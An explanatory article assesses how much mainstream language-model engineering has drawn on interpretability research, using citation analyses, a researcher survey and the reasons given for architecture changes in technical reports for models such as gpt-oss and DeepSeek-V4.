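# How much mainstream model engineering has drawn on interpretability findings

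## What would count as engineering drawing on interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent and how the network turns an input into an output. Model engineering is the work of building networks for use, which involves choosing an architecture and a training method, compressing the finished model, and making it run efficiently. Both deal with the same networks, so an interpretability result could in principle help an engineer build a better or more efficient model. Researchers disagree about how often that has happened and whether it would be a good thing.

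Much of the field's appeal comes from safety. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out to reverse-engineer small language models, hoping that such work would explain existing safety problems and help people anticipate those of future models. The same understanding can also serve other purposes, since someone who knows which component does a job can monitor it, remove it, or build a more efficient one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) list faster growth in capabilities among the risks of the research. They judge that it has historically had little such effect, with some recent exceptions, and note that some researchers recommend publishing selectively. By contrast, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) worry that the research leads to too few decisions.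 They want the field to judge its work by the decisions it leads to, including those that improve performance.

Nobody has measured well how much interpretability research improves safety or how much it advances capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to mitigate downside risks as an open question. The feared effect is usually called capability spillover, meaning an increase in what AI systems can do, or a fall in their cost, caused by research done for another purpose. Estimating it requires some agreement on what counts as a case, which takes a little knowledge of how the models work.

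### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The original transformer's vectors had 512 entries (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

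Attention is how information gets from one token's position to another's. Each layer contains several attention heads working side by side (the original transformer had eight). For the current token, a head computes a vector known as a query; for that token and every earlier one it computes a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the key's number of entries. That yields one score per token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

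weight of token *j* = exp(score of *j*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are always positive and add up to one, even when no earlier token helps with the prediction. An attention map is a picture of these weights.

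The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector (to 2,048 numbers in the original design), sets negative numbers to zero and compresses the result back to the vector's initial size. Interpretability researchers associate these layers with factual recall, among other functions.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

vector after a layer = vector before + attention output + feed-forward output

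The residual stream is the running total of a token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers.

Engineers also need a score for the whole model. A common one is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If the model assigns probability *P* to a text of *n* tokens, its perplexity is *P* to the power −1/*n*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, warns that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons work best between models that split it the same way.

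Ablation means removing a part to see what changes, but the word covers two different procedures. Interpretability researchers switch off part of a trained model, such as an attention head, and see which behaviour suffers. Automated versions repeat this for many components and record the effects. Engineers more often train a second model without the part and compare the scores. This shows whether a design choice improves the model's scores, but it does not count as an interpretability finding because, on its own, it does not show what the network computes.

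### Five grades of influence

Researchers might find that a quarter of a trained language model's attention heads put nearly all their weight on the previous token. A popular model might also replace those heads with a fixed connection to the previous token that takes little compute. The finding and the design would fit together very well, but whether one led to the other would depend on the history, and at least five histories are possible.

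In the most favourable case, the engineers read about the heads, reasoned that full attention was wasteful for such a simple job, built the fixed connection, and gave this reason in their report. The finding is then the *source* of the design, because it came first and the engineers say the design follows from it.

A finding can also supply a *design test*, which helps engineers choose among designs that the finding didn't suggest. For example, engineers might already have ten candidate replacements for attention when they learn from the finding that a language model has to look up the preceding token. They write a small exercise that checks for this ability and drop the seven candidates that fail. The fixed connection is one of the three that remain.

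Engineers who are short of memory bandwidth might instead try the fixed connection because it suits their chips, and keep it because perplexity doesn't change. The paper about the heads may have been public for two years, but they didn't use it. This is *independent discovery*, which can result from search or intuition as well as from hardware constraints.

In *later explanation*, the engineering comes before the interpretability finding. The engineers tried the connection on a hunch and it worked, but no one could say why. A year after the release, researchers looked inside older models, found the heads, and offered them as the reason. A design can have both of these labels if engineers discover it unaided and researchers explain it afterwards.

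The weakest grade is the *background citation*. The engineers' report cites the paper about the heads as related work, but the model would have been the same without that paper.

Interpretability papers often end by remarking, sometimes vaguely, that their results might help someone design better architectures. Such a remark does not count as engineering drawing on interpretability until someone builds such an architecture. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

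### Evidence for each grade

| Grade | Order of dates | What the designers write | Does the design differ because of the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Finding first | They give the finding as their reason | Yes |
| Design test | Finding first | They describe a task or measure that comes from the finding | Yes, in which candidate they chose |
| Independent discovery | Either | They give another reason, such as speed or search results | No |
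| Later explanation | Design first | They give no mechanism, or a different one | No |
| Background citation | Finding first | They mention the finding, but no step depends on it | No |

Dates are the easiest of these to check, and they can rule out influence but never establish it. A laboratory knows its own results before it publishes them, and a model can take many months to get from a design decision to a release, so a gap of a few weeks between two papers is weak evidence for or against influence.

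The designers' own words are usually the best evidence, though they are imperfect, because researchers tidy up their accounts of how they arrived at an idea and companies have commercial reasons to leave those accounts out. Statements by third parties deserve less weight. For instance, Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. (An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.) That may well be right, but Mamba's grade has to rest on what its designers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, wrote.

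The same position paper offers a useful, strict standard for judging whether a design differs because of a finding. It defines an action as a decision, made in response to an interpretability insight, that "would not have been taken otherwise". The term "residual stream" has been influential but does not meet this standard. It has passed from interpretability into general use, and Jurafsky and Martin teach it to students, crediting the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Yet the networks are the same as before. Elhage and colleagues present their account as a mathematically equivalent way to describe existing transformers, trace the underlying construction to much older networks, and warn that running attention in their rewritten form would be "horribly inefficient". Their account changed how people talk and think about the architecture. That could matter a good deal for later designs, but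 someone would have to identify a design that resulted from it.

The table doesn't consider whether engineers could have reached the same design without the finding. Engineers can often improve a network by experiment, without understanding how it works. Orgad and colleagues say that architectures currently improve largely through trial and error, and Microsoft AI (2026) describes a focus on "empirically-driven iterative improvements" to architecture and data for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. If experiments would have turned up the fixed connection four months later anyway, then the finding saved four months. This difference between what happened and what would have happened without the finding is its counterfactual contribution, which can be small even when the finding was clearly a source of the design. We can't observe that difference directly. The closest substitute is a second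 team that reached the same design without the finding, so independent discoveries are informative even about cases where interpretability came first.

### Two definitions that move the answer

While generating text, a transformer normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. An engineer trying to reduce memory use might plot some attention maps, notice that many tokens receive hardly any weight, and delete their keys and values. It is not obvious whether this would count as drawing on interpretability.

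*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes several meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", and the engineer's work qualifies under only some of them. In one sense, the term covers any research that describes a model's activations or weights, which includes plotting attention maps. In another, it means the output of a particular community that grew up around Chris Olah's work from 2020 onwards and drew many of its members from people worried about existential risk. The engineer does not belong to that community, and neither do the language researchers who had been analysing attention maps and single neurons for years, with a popular workshop of their own since 2018. Sorting by community gives some odd results. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a well-known guide that classed activation patching, which tests components by intervening on their activity, as mechanistic interpretability,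 but placed the paper it credited for the technique outside the field.

Barez and colleagues use a criterion that falls between these and is based on method. An analysis must examine the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. An engineer who only looks at the maps doesn't meet the causal requirement, but deleting the entries and measuring the effect on perplexity is arguably an ablation, which would qualify.

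The broad sense of "interpretability finding" is better for studying what engineers use. It covers any result about what a trained network computes or represents internally, whoever obtained it and for whatever purpose, because the source does not affect how useful the result is to a designer. The source does matter for capability spillover. An engineer who inspects a model to save memory is doing engineering research for an engineering purpose, so the result is not spillover. A count under the broad sense will therefore overstate what safety-motivated research has contributed to capabilities. Anyone who counts has to draw this line somewhere, as Marius Mosbach and colleagues did for their study of citations.

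Even the broad sense excludes scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's size and training data to its performance. Discoveries about these laws are probably the most consequential of the exceptions that Bereska and Gavves give to their verdict of little impact. But researchers find scaling laws by training many models and recording the scores, which doesn't require looking inside any of them.

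The same list includes architectures inspired by induction heads. Whether those count depends on what "mainstream" means. If it means methods that researchers have published and shown to work, they qualify, along with a fair number of others. Orgad and colleagues cite techniques for editing facts in a trained model and a fine-tuning (further training on new data) method inspired by interpretability findings. If "mainstream" means techniques found in widely used released models or standard toolkits, each of these needs evidence of adoption as well as a good result. The designs that meet this standard are of a different kind. Barez and colleagues mention grouped-query attention in Meta's Llama 3, where several heads share keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3, where each token passes through only some of the feed-forward units.

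Estimates of spillover depend on mainstream adoption in this second sense, since a method that stays in a research prototype adds little to what deployed AI systems can do. Such adoption can be missed because companies do not always disclose how their proprietary models work. A technique that began as an interpretability finding could be in daily use by millions of people without appearing in any public record.

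## Citation counts and a survey of researchers

Secrecy about individual models is less of a problem when counting how often researchers in general use interpretability work. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), the only large study of this kind, tested critics' complaint that interpretability research offers few insights anyone can act on, and so has little effect on how people design and build language models. The study analysed citations and surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies and builds computer systems for human language. Its overall verdict is favourable to interpretability, but the results that bear on model engineering are much weaker than the rest.

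### What the graph contains

Mosbach and colleagues started with the 9,248 papers that two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, published between 2018 and 2023. They used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to add every paper that these cite and every paper that cites them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

Since 2020 both conferences have had a track for "interpretability and analysis", and 477 of the starting papers belong to it. It covers any work aimed at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or how they work inside. That is broader than interpretability findings, because a paper that only records which questions a model gets wrong would qualify. The breadth makes a large difference to the counts. The two conferences accepted 160 such papers in 2023. For the same year, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports just nine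 publications from a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus, a large index of academic literature. The paper treats mechanistic interpretability as a small part of research on explaining AI.

The starting set also leaves out much of the work that people worried about capability spillover have in mind. It has no papers from ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML, the main machine-learning conferences. It also has no posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two websites that carry a lot of mechanistic work, and none of Anthropic's web articles. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge these omissions. The graph also misses a large part of the mechanistic interpretability literature because it was published after their cut-off date. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the subject at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth.

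About 176,000 papers in the graph came from outside the starting set and had no conference track on record. Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each paper's track from its title and abstract, choosing among 11 tracks and an "other" category. Its F1 score on papers it had not seen was 0.61 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct, with recall, the share of papers deserving the label that receive it. The score is not high, but some of the errors are debatable because many papers would fit more than one track.

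For this purpose the classifier mainly needs to tell interpretability papers from the rest, and there the results look better. It was right about 78.1% of 105 interpretability papers that survey respondents had suggested, and about 87.8% of 556 papers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. But the 87.8% is less impressive than it sounds. Only 50 of the 556 were interpretability papers, so a program that never used the interpretability label would have scored 91%. On this set the classifier never applied the label wrongly, but it found just 42% of the papers that deserved it. (The published figures don't quite fit together: 87.8% accuracy means 68 errors, and a classifier that makes no false alarms can't miss 68 papers out of 50.)

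Mosbach and colleagues argue that the interpretability papers the classifier misses make their positive results conservative. But these misses inflate the number of citations from other fields, because a missed paper's citations of other interpretability papers count as coming from outside the field.

### Who cites interpretability papers

Most citations of interpretability papers come from outside the subfield. The classifier missed some papers, so its count alone would be weak evidence, but Mosbach and colleagues confirmed the result using only conference papers with a known track. Of 2,283 citations of interpretability papers, 846 (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers and about 63% came from elsewhere. Interpretability is roughly in the middle of the tracks on this measure, so the result isn't distinctive.

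In the conference data, 11.2% of the references in papers from the large-language-model track go to interpretability papers, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis (working out whether a text is positive or negative). Papers that the classifier labels as machine learning or efficient methods also cite interpretability more than most. These are the parts of NLP closest to model engineering, so the people best placed to use interpretability findings are at least aware of them.

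Comparing total citation counts between subfields can mislead, because a few famous papers receive most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the Citation Success Index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen interpretability paper has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another track in the same year. An index of 50% means no difference. In 2023 it was 57.1% against machine translation and 60.5% against efficient methods, and it was below 50% only against ethics (45.8%) and large language models (29.1%). In 2021, however, it was below 50% against nine of the 17 tracks with a score.

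They also measured betweenness centrality, which captures how often a paper serves as a bridge. For any two papers in the graph, there is at least one shortest chain of citations that connects them. The betweenness of a paper *v* is

sum, over all pairs of other papers, of (shortest chains through *v* ÷ all shortest chains between the pair)

usually divided by the number of pairs. The median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large-language-model track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. A paper can score well without many citations (the correlation between the two was 0.328), so this is partly new information. It suggests that interpretability papers link areas of NLP that otherwise have little to do with each other. But a paper would also score well if researchers on translation, dialogue and social bias all mentioned it once in their introductions and then ignored it. Neither measure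 separates mention from use.

### From mention to use

Mosbach and colleagues used labels that Semantic Scholar automatically attaches to citations. One set of labels shows whether a paper is cited as background, for its method, or to compare results. Influential interpretability papers are cited mostly as background, less often for methods, and least often for comparison. The most-cited papers from other tracks are cited mainly for methods, partly because many of them present datasets and models, such as the question set HotpotQA and the language model BART, which people cite when they use them.

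Another label marks some citations as "highly influential". Mosbach and colleagues found 456 papers outside the subfield with a highly influential citation of at least one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Two of the researchers read the titles and abstracts of all 456 and noted their themes. More than 33% of the papers proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues call these papers concrete counterexamples to the claim that interpretability does not influence improvements to models.

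That is a generous reading. By the same coding, 32% of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability also propose a new method, so a third may be typical of NLP papers. A title and abstract also rarely show whether a method follows from a particular finding. Some of the papers with new methods concern in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and cite an analysis of how such examples work. Others aim to reduce social bias and cite datasets that measure stereotypes. Those datasets test only a model's outputs, so using them to reduce bias may be valuable, but it doesn't draw on a finding about the model's internal computation. Papers on pre-training and architecture, which are central to model engineering, are also less common among the 456 than papers on bias and reasoning.

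Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability. Of these, 22 had a highly influential citation of an interpretability paper and 28 had none. They conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. That may be right, but the numbers don't establish it. Someone who trusts the "highly influential" label could call 22 of 50, or 44%, a remarkable success for a subfield with a reputation for being useless. The 50 are also all conference papers, so they exclude the many models that companies describe only in their own reports.

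The "highly influential" label is based on a method from *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). An expert read 465 citations between NLP papers and judged each one important if the citing paper used or extended the earlier work, and incidental if it only discussed the work or compared against it. The expert judged 14.6% to be important. Valenzuela and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict these judgements from clues such as how often the citing paper mentions the earlier one, whether the two share an author, and whether phrases like "we follow" appear near the citation. The most useful clue was the number of mentions in each section of the paper. When the classifier was set to find 90% of the important citations, about 65% of those it flagged were important.

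*In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (Arnaout, Sternlicht and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same method on new data and got worse results, using a slightly different definition of influence that also counts criticism and correction. Only 72% of the citations the method flagged were influential, and it found only 46% of the influential ones. If those rates held for the 50 papers, one that made real use of a single interpretability paper would have a slightly better than even chance of being wrongly placed among the 28. A paper that cited many interpretability papers in passing would have many chances to be wrongly placed among the 22. The split of 22 to 28 is therefore very rough evidence in either direction.

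Even a correct label falls well short of the *source* grade, which requires the designers to say that their design follows from the finding. Running someone's evaluation dataset or borrowing a tool to draw a figure counts as use.

The purpose labels are even less reliable. They come from a classifier called Structural Scaffolds, and when Arnaout and colleagues converted its labels into "influence" and "no influence", it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing at random. The test is somewhat unfair, since nobody built the classifier to detect influence. The "method" label is also very broad. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025), which uses the same three classes, defines it as making use of "a method, tool, approach or dataset".

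Still, the finding that interpretability papers are cited mainly as background is believable, because most papers are cited that way. For *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*, by Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2018), trained annotators read 1,969 citations in NLP papers. They marked 1,021 (52%) as background, 365 (19%) as uses of data or methods, 98 as motivation, and only 73 as extensions of the earlier work. The true share of background is probably higher, since Jurgens and colleagues looked for extra examples of some rarer kinds. Arnaout and colleagues applied their own classifier to 70,000 passages containing citations and found no sign of influence in about 66% of those from computer science. For papers from the last five years the figure was only 42%, perhaps because people build on new work and later mention it out of courtesy.

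*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which some 9,380 authors rated the influence of 17,154 references in their own papers on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2, where 1 meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. Such ratings come unusually close to measuring a counterfactual contribution. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 15.6% with 1,000 and 20.6% with 10,000.

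The survey's 15 fields did not include computer science. If the same pattern holds there, raw counts understate the influence of the best-known interpretability papers relative to obscure ones. But even for a paper with 10,000 citations, only about one in five of those citations would reflect a major influence.

### What researchers say about their own field

The questionnaire avoids some of these problems because people can report influences they never cited. Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. They defined interpretability for respondents as broadly as in the citation counts, with examples ranging from mechanistic interpretability to the analysis of model bias.

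Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without findings from interpretability and analysis, and how far they agreed that it would have been impossible. Most agreed with "slower" but not with "impossible". Asking about counterfactual contribution is sensible, but "slower" could mean a delay of a week or of three years. Mosbach and colleagues also deliberately left "progress" undefined, so a researcher who cares about understanding language models and one who cares about benchmark scores could give the same answer for different reasons.

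The answers about people's own work are more specific:

| Effect on the respondent's own work | Works on interpretability | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Provides research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their picture of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine people said interpretability research had no effect on their work. The typical respondent outside the subfield reported using its concepts "sometimes" in day-to-day work. The question gave probing, induction heads and the residual stream as examples, so people who reported using the concepts may only use the vocabulary.

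Mosbach and colleagues asked researchers how important interpretability was for work in five areas, and engineering for large language models received the lowest ratings. For that area, 47% chose "somewhat important" and 31% "not important", which leaves about 22% for "very important". By comparison, 63% chose "very important" for factuality and reasoning, and 72% for bias and other societal questions.

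This is probably the most relevant number in the survey, but it depends on what respondents took "engineering" to mean. An earlier question described it as distributed training and inference on different hardware, training dynamics and unstable optimisation. Someone with that list in mind would be thinking about keeping thousands of chips busy, and knowing what an attention head does is little help with that. The same question listed compression separately, under compute-efficient models. Mosbach and colleagues did not ask how important interpretability was for that area, and they did not ask about architecture as an area of work.

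Respondents' most common reason for thinking interpretability important was understanding the limits and capabilities of models (90%), followed by explaining models to users (66%), making them more trustworthy (59%) and improving their capabilities (50%). Developing new architectures and making models more efficient were also options, but neither was among the top four. The 50% figure is notable because people worried about spillover fear that interpretability research will improve capabilities. But respondents were saying why the research matters, and they could believe it will improve capabilities without being able to name a case where it has.

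Respondents who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts gave it less credit for progress in NLP than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may judge the field more accurately because they know it better. They also point out that insiders read the average paper, while outsiders mostly see the few that became famous. Both explanations seem plausible. Under the second explanation, both groups could be right, because a few papers could have made the field matter even if most of the literature changed nothing.

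The sample is the survey's biggest weakness. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and described it as being about the impact of interpretability research. The invitation encouraged people with no interest in the subject to take part, but they had little reason to spend 12 minutes on it. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called the research important, which suggests that many uninterested people did not take part. The respondents were also mostly academics. PhD students made up 41%, 27 respondents were industry researchers, and only one was a practitioner who did not do research. Ten listed compute-efficient models among their research areas. Engineers who build widely used models are a small group and may be almost absent from the sample, so their own accounts are better evidence of what they use.

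*is interpretability for control or for science* gives a first-hand account of a workshop on actionable interpretability held a year later, where someone asked the panel how to interest other fields, given that outsiders "often consider interpretability not that useful". One question is weak evidence of what outsiders think, but it suggests that at least some interpretability researchers would have been surprised by how favorably outsiders in the survey viewed their field.

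In the survey's free-text answers, the most common complaint was that the field lacks a big picture, raised in a quarter of the replies about what was missing. The next most common was a lack of practical use, improvements to models and results that people can act on. Among those who did not find the research useful for their own work, several believed that good models need only scale and performance, and that interpretability helps people understand models but not build them. Others rejected the premise and valued the research as science, whether or not it improved performance. One respondent objected that the questions covered whether the research helps, but not whether it is a better use of time than the alternatives. This is a good objection, since nobody has compared what interpretability contributes to model engineering with what the same people would have contributed by working on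 models directly.

### A stronger summary of the same study

Two years later, Orgad and colleagues summarised these results much more starkly, writing that the study showed the impact of interpretability to be predominantly conceptual and that "most citations do not credit changes to training, architecture, or evaluation". But Mosbach and colleagues did not record what citations give credit for. Under their purpose labels, a paper that redesigned its attention layers because of a finding falls in the same "method" class as one that borrowed a dataset.

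The claim is probably true of training and architecture, if only because so few citations of any kind attribute a change to the cited work. It is least certain for evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues found that evaluation was a main contribution of 32% of the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, and the stereotype datasets behind some of the bias-reduction methods are evaluation tools. People presumably cite those papers for evaluation.

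Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva helped carry out the study and also co-wrote the position paper, so its bleak summary is not an outsider's misreading. In 2024, however, they and their colleagues had described the same results as "a very positive view" of the field. The bleak summary better suits the position paper's argument, and its sentence about citations is best read as informed opinion.

The 21.8% figure for workshop submissions comes from the same passage in Orgad and colleagues. It concerns whether papers propose any action, not whether anyone took it. A submission was counted if even one reviewer complained that it proposed none. But people submitting to a workshop about actionable interpretability had a strong reason to stress the uses of their work, so the share in the wider literature could easily be higher.

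### Later counts

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer papers or with the machine-learning conferences included. Two bibliometric studies from 2025 cover interpretability as one of several topics, and their results are only indirectly relevant to the question.

In *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) tried to estimate what would have happened without a given line of research. Using papers from major AI conferences, they compared changes in publication and citation figures before and after a landmark event, for papers on the topic and for other papers. For interpretability, the event was the 2016 publication of LIME, a technique that explains individual predictions. They estimated an average effect of 5.26% for interpretability and 16.35% for deep learning, which is 3.1 times as large.

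The figures measure what researchers publish and cite, so they don't show that interpretability has had a third of deep learning's influence on engineering. The interpretability data also end in 2020, before most of the work on the internals of large language models. The method assumes that the two groups of papers would otherwise have followed parallel trends, but Ochiai and Matsuo report that this assumption failed in several cases.

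*Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (Zhang, 2025) comes closer to measuring practical use because its data include patents. Zhang sorted 21,104 papers from the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences into 25 topics. For each topic, Zhang divided the average number of citations per paper by the average for all papers, so a score above 1 means more citations than average. Papers on interpretability and analysis scored above 1 in the media and in policy documents. Language modelling was the only topic to score above 1 on every measure, so interpretability was no better than average in academic citations, patents, or both.

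The topics that Zhang lists as strong in patents are practical ones, such as language modelling, information retrieval, speech processing and machine translation. The number of times people copied a paper's code on GitHub, a software-sharing website, shows a similar preference. Zhang does not single out interpretability on either measure. This fits the survey's low rating for engineering, and it doesn't depend on who chose to answer the survey. But AI companies keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them, and Zhang did not separate patents that use a paper's idea from those that mention it as background.

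## Reasons given in the technical reports of released models

Companies that publicly release a model's weights usually publish a technical report on how they built it. These reports are more direct evidence than citations or patents, because in them a model's designers describe what they changed and sometimes why.

One way to audit a report is to list every departure from the original 2017 transformer in its architecture section, along with the developers' stated reason and citations. The reason may be efficiency, stability (keeping the numbers in the network from growing out of control during training), a comparison of models with and without the change, earlier practice, or a finding about a model's internals. Developers can also mention a finding without offering it as a reason, so it helps to search the report for "sink", "induction", "outlier" and "massive activation" before concluding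 that it mentions none. An attention sink is the tendency of attention heads to put much of their weight on an early token that carries little information. Outliers are entries in a network's vectors that are far larger than the rest, and massive activations are the most extreme outliers.

### The gpt-oss model card

In August 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The architecture subsection of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes nine changes and cites twelve works, numbered 6 to 17.

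| Change from the original transformer | Reason given | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square normalisation, which rescales each vector by its overall size | None | 6 |
| Normalisation before each attention and feed-forward part instead of after it | Earlier practice (GPT-2) | 7, 8 |
| Mixture-of-experts layers, with 4 of 128 (or 32) experts active per token | None | None |
| SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward unit, with some modifications | None | 9 |
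| Attention limited to a window of 128 tokens in every other layer | Earlier practice (GPT-3) | 10, 11 |
| Grouped-query attention | None | 12, 13 |
| Rotary position embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating its queries and keys | None | 14 |
| YaRN, a way of stretching those embeddings | Longer texts, up to 131,072 tokens | 15 |
| A learned bias in each head's softmax | Lets a head pay no attention to any token | 16, 17 |

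Seven of the twelve works cited introduce components, two describe GPT-2 and GPT-3, and one analyses where normalisation should go. The other two, a 2023 blog post by Evan Miller and a paper by Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, concern attention sinks and are cited in the sentence about the softmax bias. Interpretability work therefore accounts for two of the twelve references, or one on a stricter count that excludes Miller's post because it argues mainly from the softmax formula.

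The paper by Ruibin Xiong and colleagues on where to place normalisation is a borderline case. It looks inside the network at the size of the signals that adjust the weights, but it does so at the start of training, before the network has learned anything, so it isn't a result about what a trained network computes.

Attention sinks don't quite meet the definition of a source for the softmax bias either, because OpenAI writes only that the bias is "similar to" the earlier work on sinks, not that the design follows from it. Still, the bias means that a head's weights no longer have to add up to one, and it would be odd to cite Xiao and colleagues for this if their finding had played no part. Attention sinks are therefore probably a source.

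OpenAI gives no reason for five of the nine changes, though it presumably had some. Elsewhere in the card, it says it stores the experts' weights at 4.25 bits per parameter so that the larger model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who wants to run the model needs to know that, but few of them need to know why it has grouped-query attention.

### Gated feed-forward layers

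For SwiGLU, the only work OpenAI cites is *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, a short paper by Noam Shazeer from 2020. Where the original feed-forward layer expands a token's vector once, Shazeer's version expands it twice, with two different matrices *W* and *V*, and uses one expansion to scale the other:

output = (Swish(*xW*) × *xV*) *W*₂

Here *x* is the token's vector, × multiplies entry by entry, and *W*₂ compresses the result. Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer made the layer a third narrower to keep the comparison fair.

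Shazeer trained several such variants and compared their scores. SwiGLU lowered the logarithm of perplexity on held-out text from 1.677 to 1.636, or about 4% lower perplexity. Shazeer offers no explanation for the improvement and attributes it to "divine benevolence".

SwiGLU is now standard in large language models, and OpenAI adopted it without giving a reason five years after it was introduced. The design spread because it scored well. Its adoption shows that engineers need little explanation before they make a change, at least when the change is easy to test and improves perplexity.

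Moving away from SwiGLU may not need an explanation either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposes replacing it with a function that avoids exponentials and divisions, because these operations slow the chip down.

### A tally of four reports

Three later reports have longer architecture sections than the gpt-oss card. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the electronics company Xiaomi. The third report is from DeepSeek.

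The table sorts the changes in all four models by the main reason the developers give. Where they give several reasons, it uses the one they discuss at greatest length. It leaves out sizes, number formats and training data, but includes one training method, the Muon optimizer, because DeepSeek presents it as one of three main changes.

| Main reason given | Number | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | gpt-oss: the five in the table above. Kimi Linear: compressed keys and values in its full-attention layers. MiMo-V2-Flash: mixture of experts, grouped-query attention, rotary embeddings on part of each vector. DeepSeek-V4: a new formula for scoring experts, a fixed choice of experts in the first layers |
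| Lower cost or faster training | 6 | Kimi Linear: linear attention. MiMo-V2-Flash: attention windows, multi-token prediction. DeepSeek-V4: compressed attention, Muon, a cheaper output step in attention |
| Stability | 6 | Kimi Linear: rescaled queries and keys, an ordinary feed-forward part in the first layer. MiMo-V2-Flash: an ordinary first layer. DeepSeek-V4: constrained hyper-connections, rescaled queries and keys, limits on SwiGLU's values |
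| Earlier practice | 5 | gpt-oss: normalisation first, attention windows. Kimi Linear: mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4: mixture of experts, multi-token prediction |
| Another reason | 5 | gpt-oss: YaRN. Kimi Linear: separate forgetting rates, no position embeddings. DeepSeek-V4: an extra attention window, rotated outputs |
| Own comparison | 3 | Kimi Linear: output gate, short convolutions. MiMo-V2-Flash: softmax bias |
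| Finding about internals | 2 | gpt-oss: softmax bias. DeepSeek-V4: softmax bias |

A finding about model internals is the main reason for two of the 38 changes, and both changes are the same device. Others might classify a few of the changes differently. The most generous classification would also include MiMo-V2-Flash's softmax bias, Kimi Linear's output gate and DeepSeek-V4's limits on SwiGLU, for a total of five.

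Counting changes also gives a small adjustment the same weight as a redesign of attention. Weighting them by importance would make interpretability look less influential, since the largest changes were made for other reasons.

### Reasons for the largest changes

DeepSeek's most elaborate change is to attention, and its stated purpose is to process very long texts efficiently. Some layers merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and each token then attends only to the 512 or 1,024 entries scored as most relevant. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the merged entries. On a million-token text, the larger version of *DeepSeek-V4* needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for keys and values.

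Merging tokens prevents a token from attending to the others in its own block, so DeepSeek's engineers add a window of recent, unmerged tokens. They also justify the window on the grounds that recent tokens are usually more relevant, but cite nothing for this. One could learn it from attention maps, but one could also guess it from reading ordinary text.

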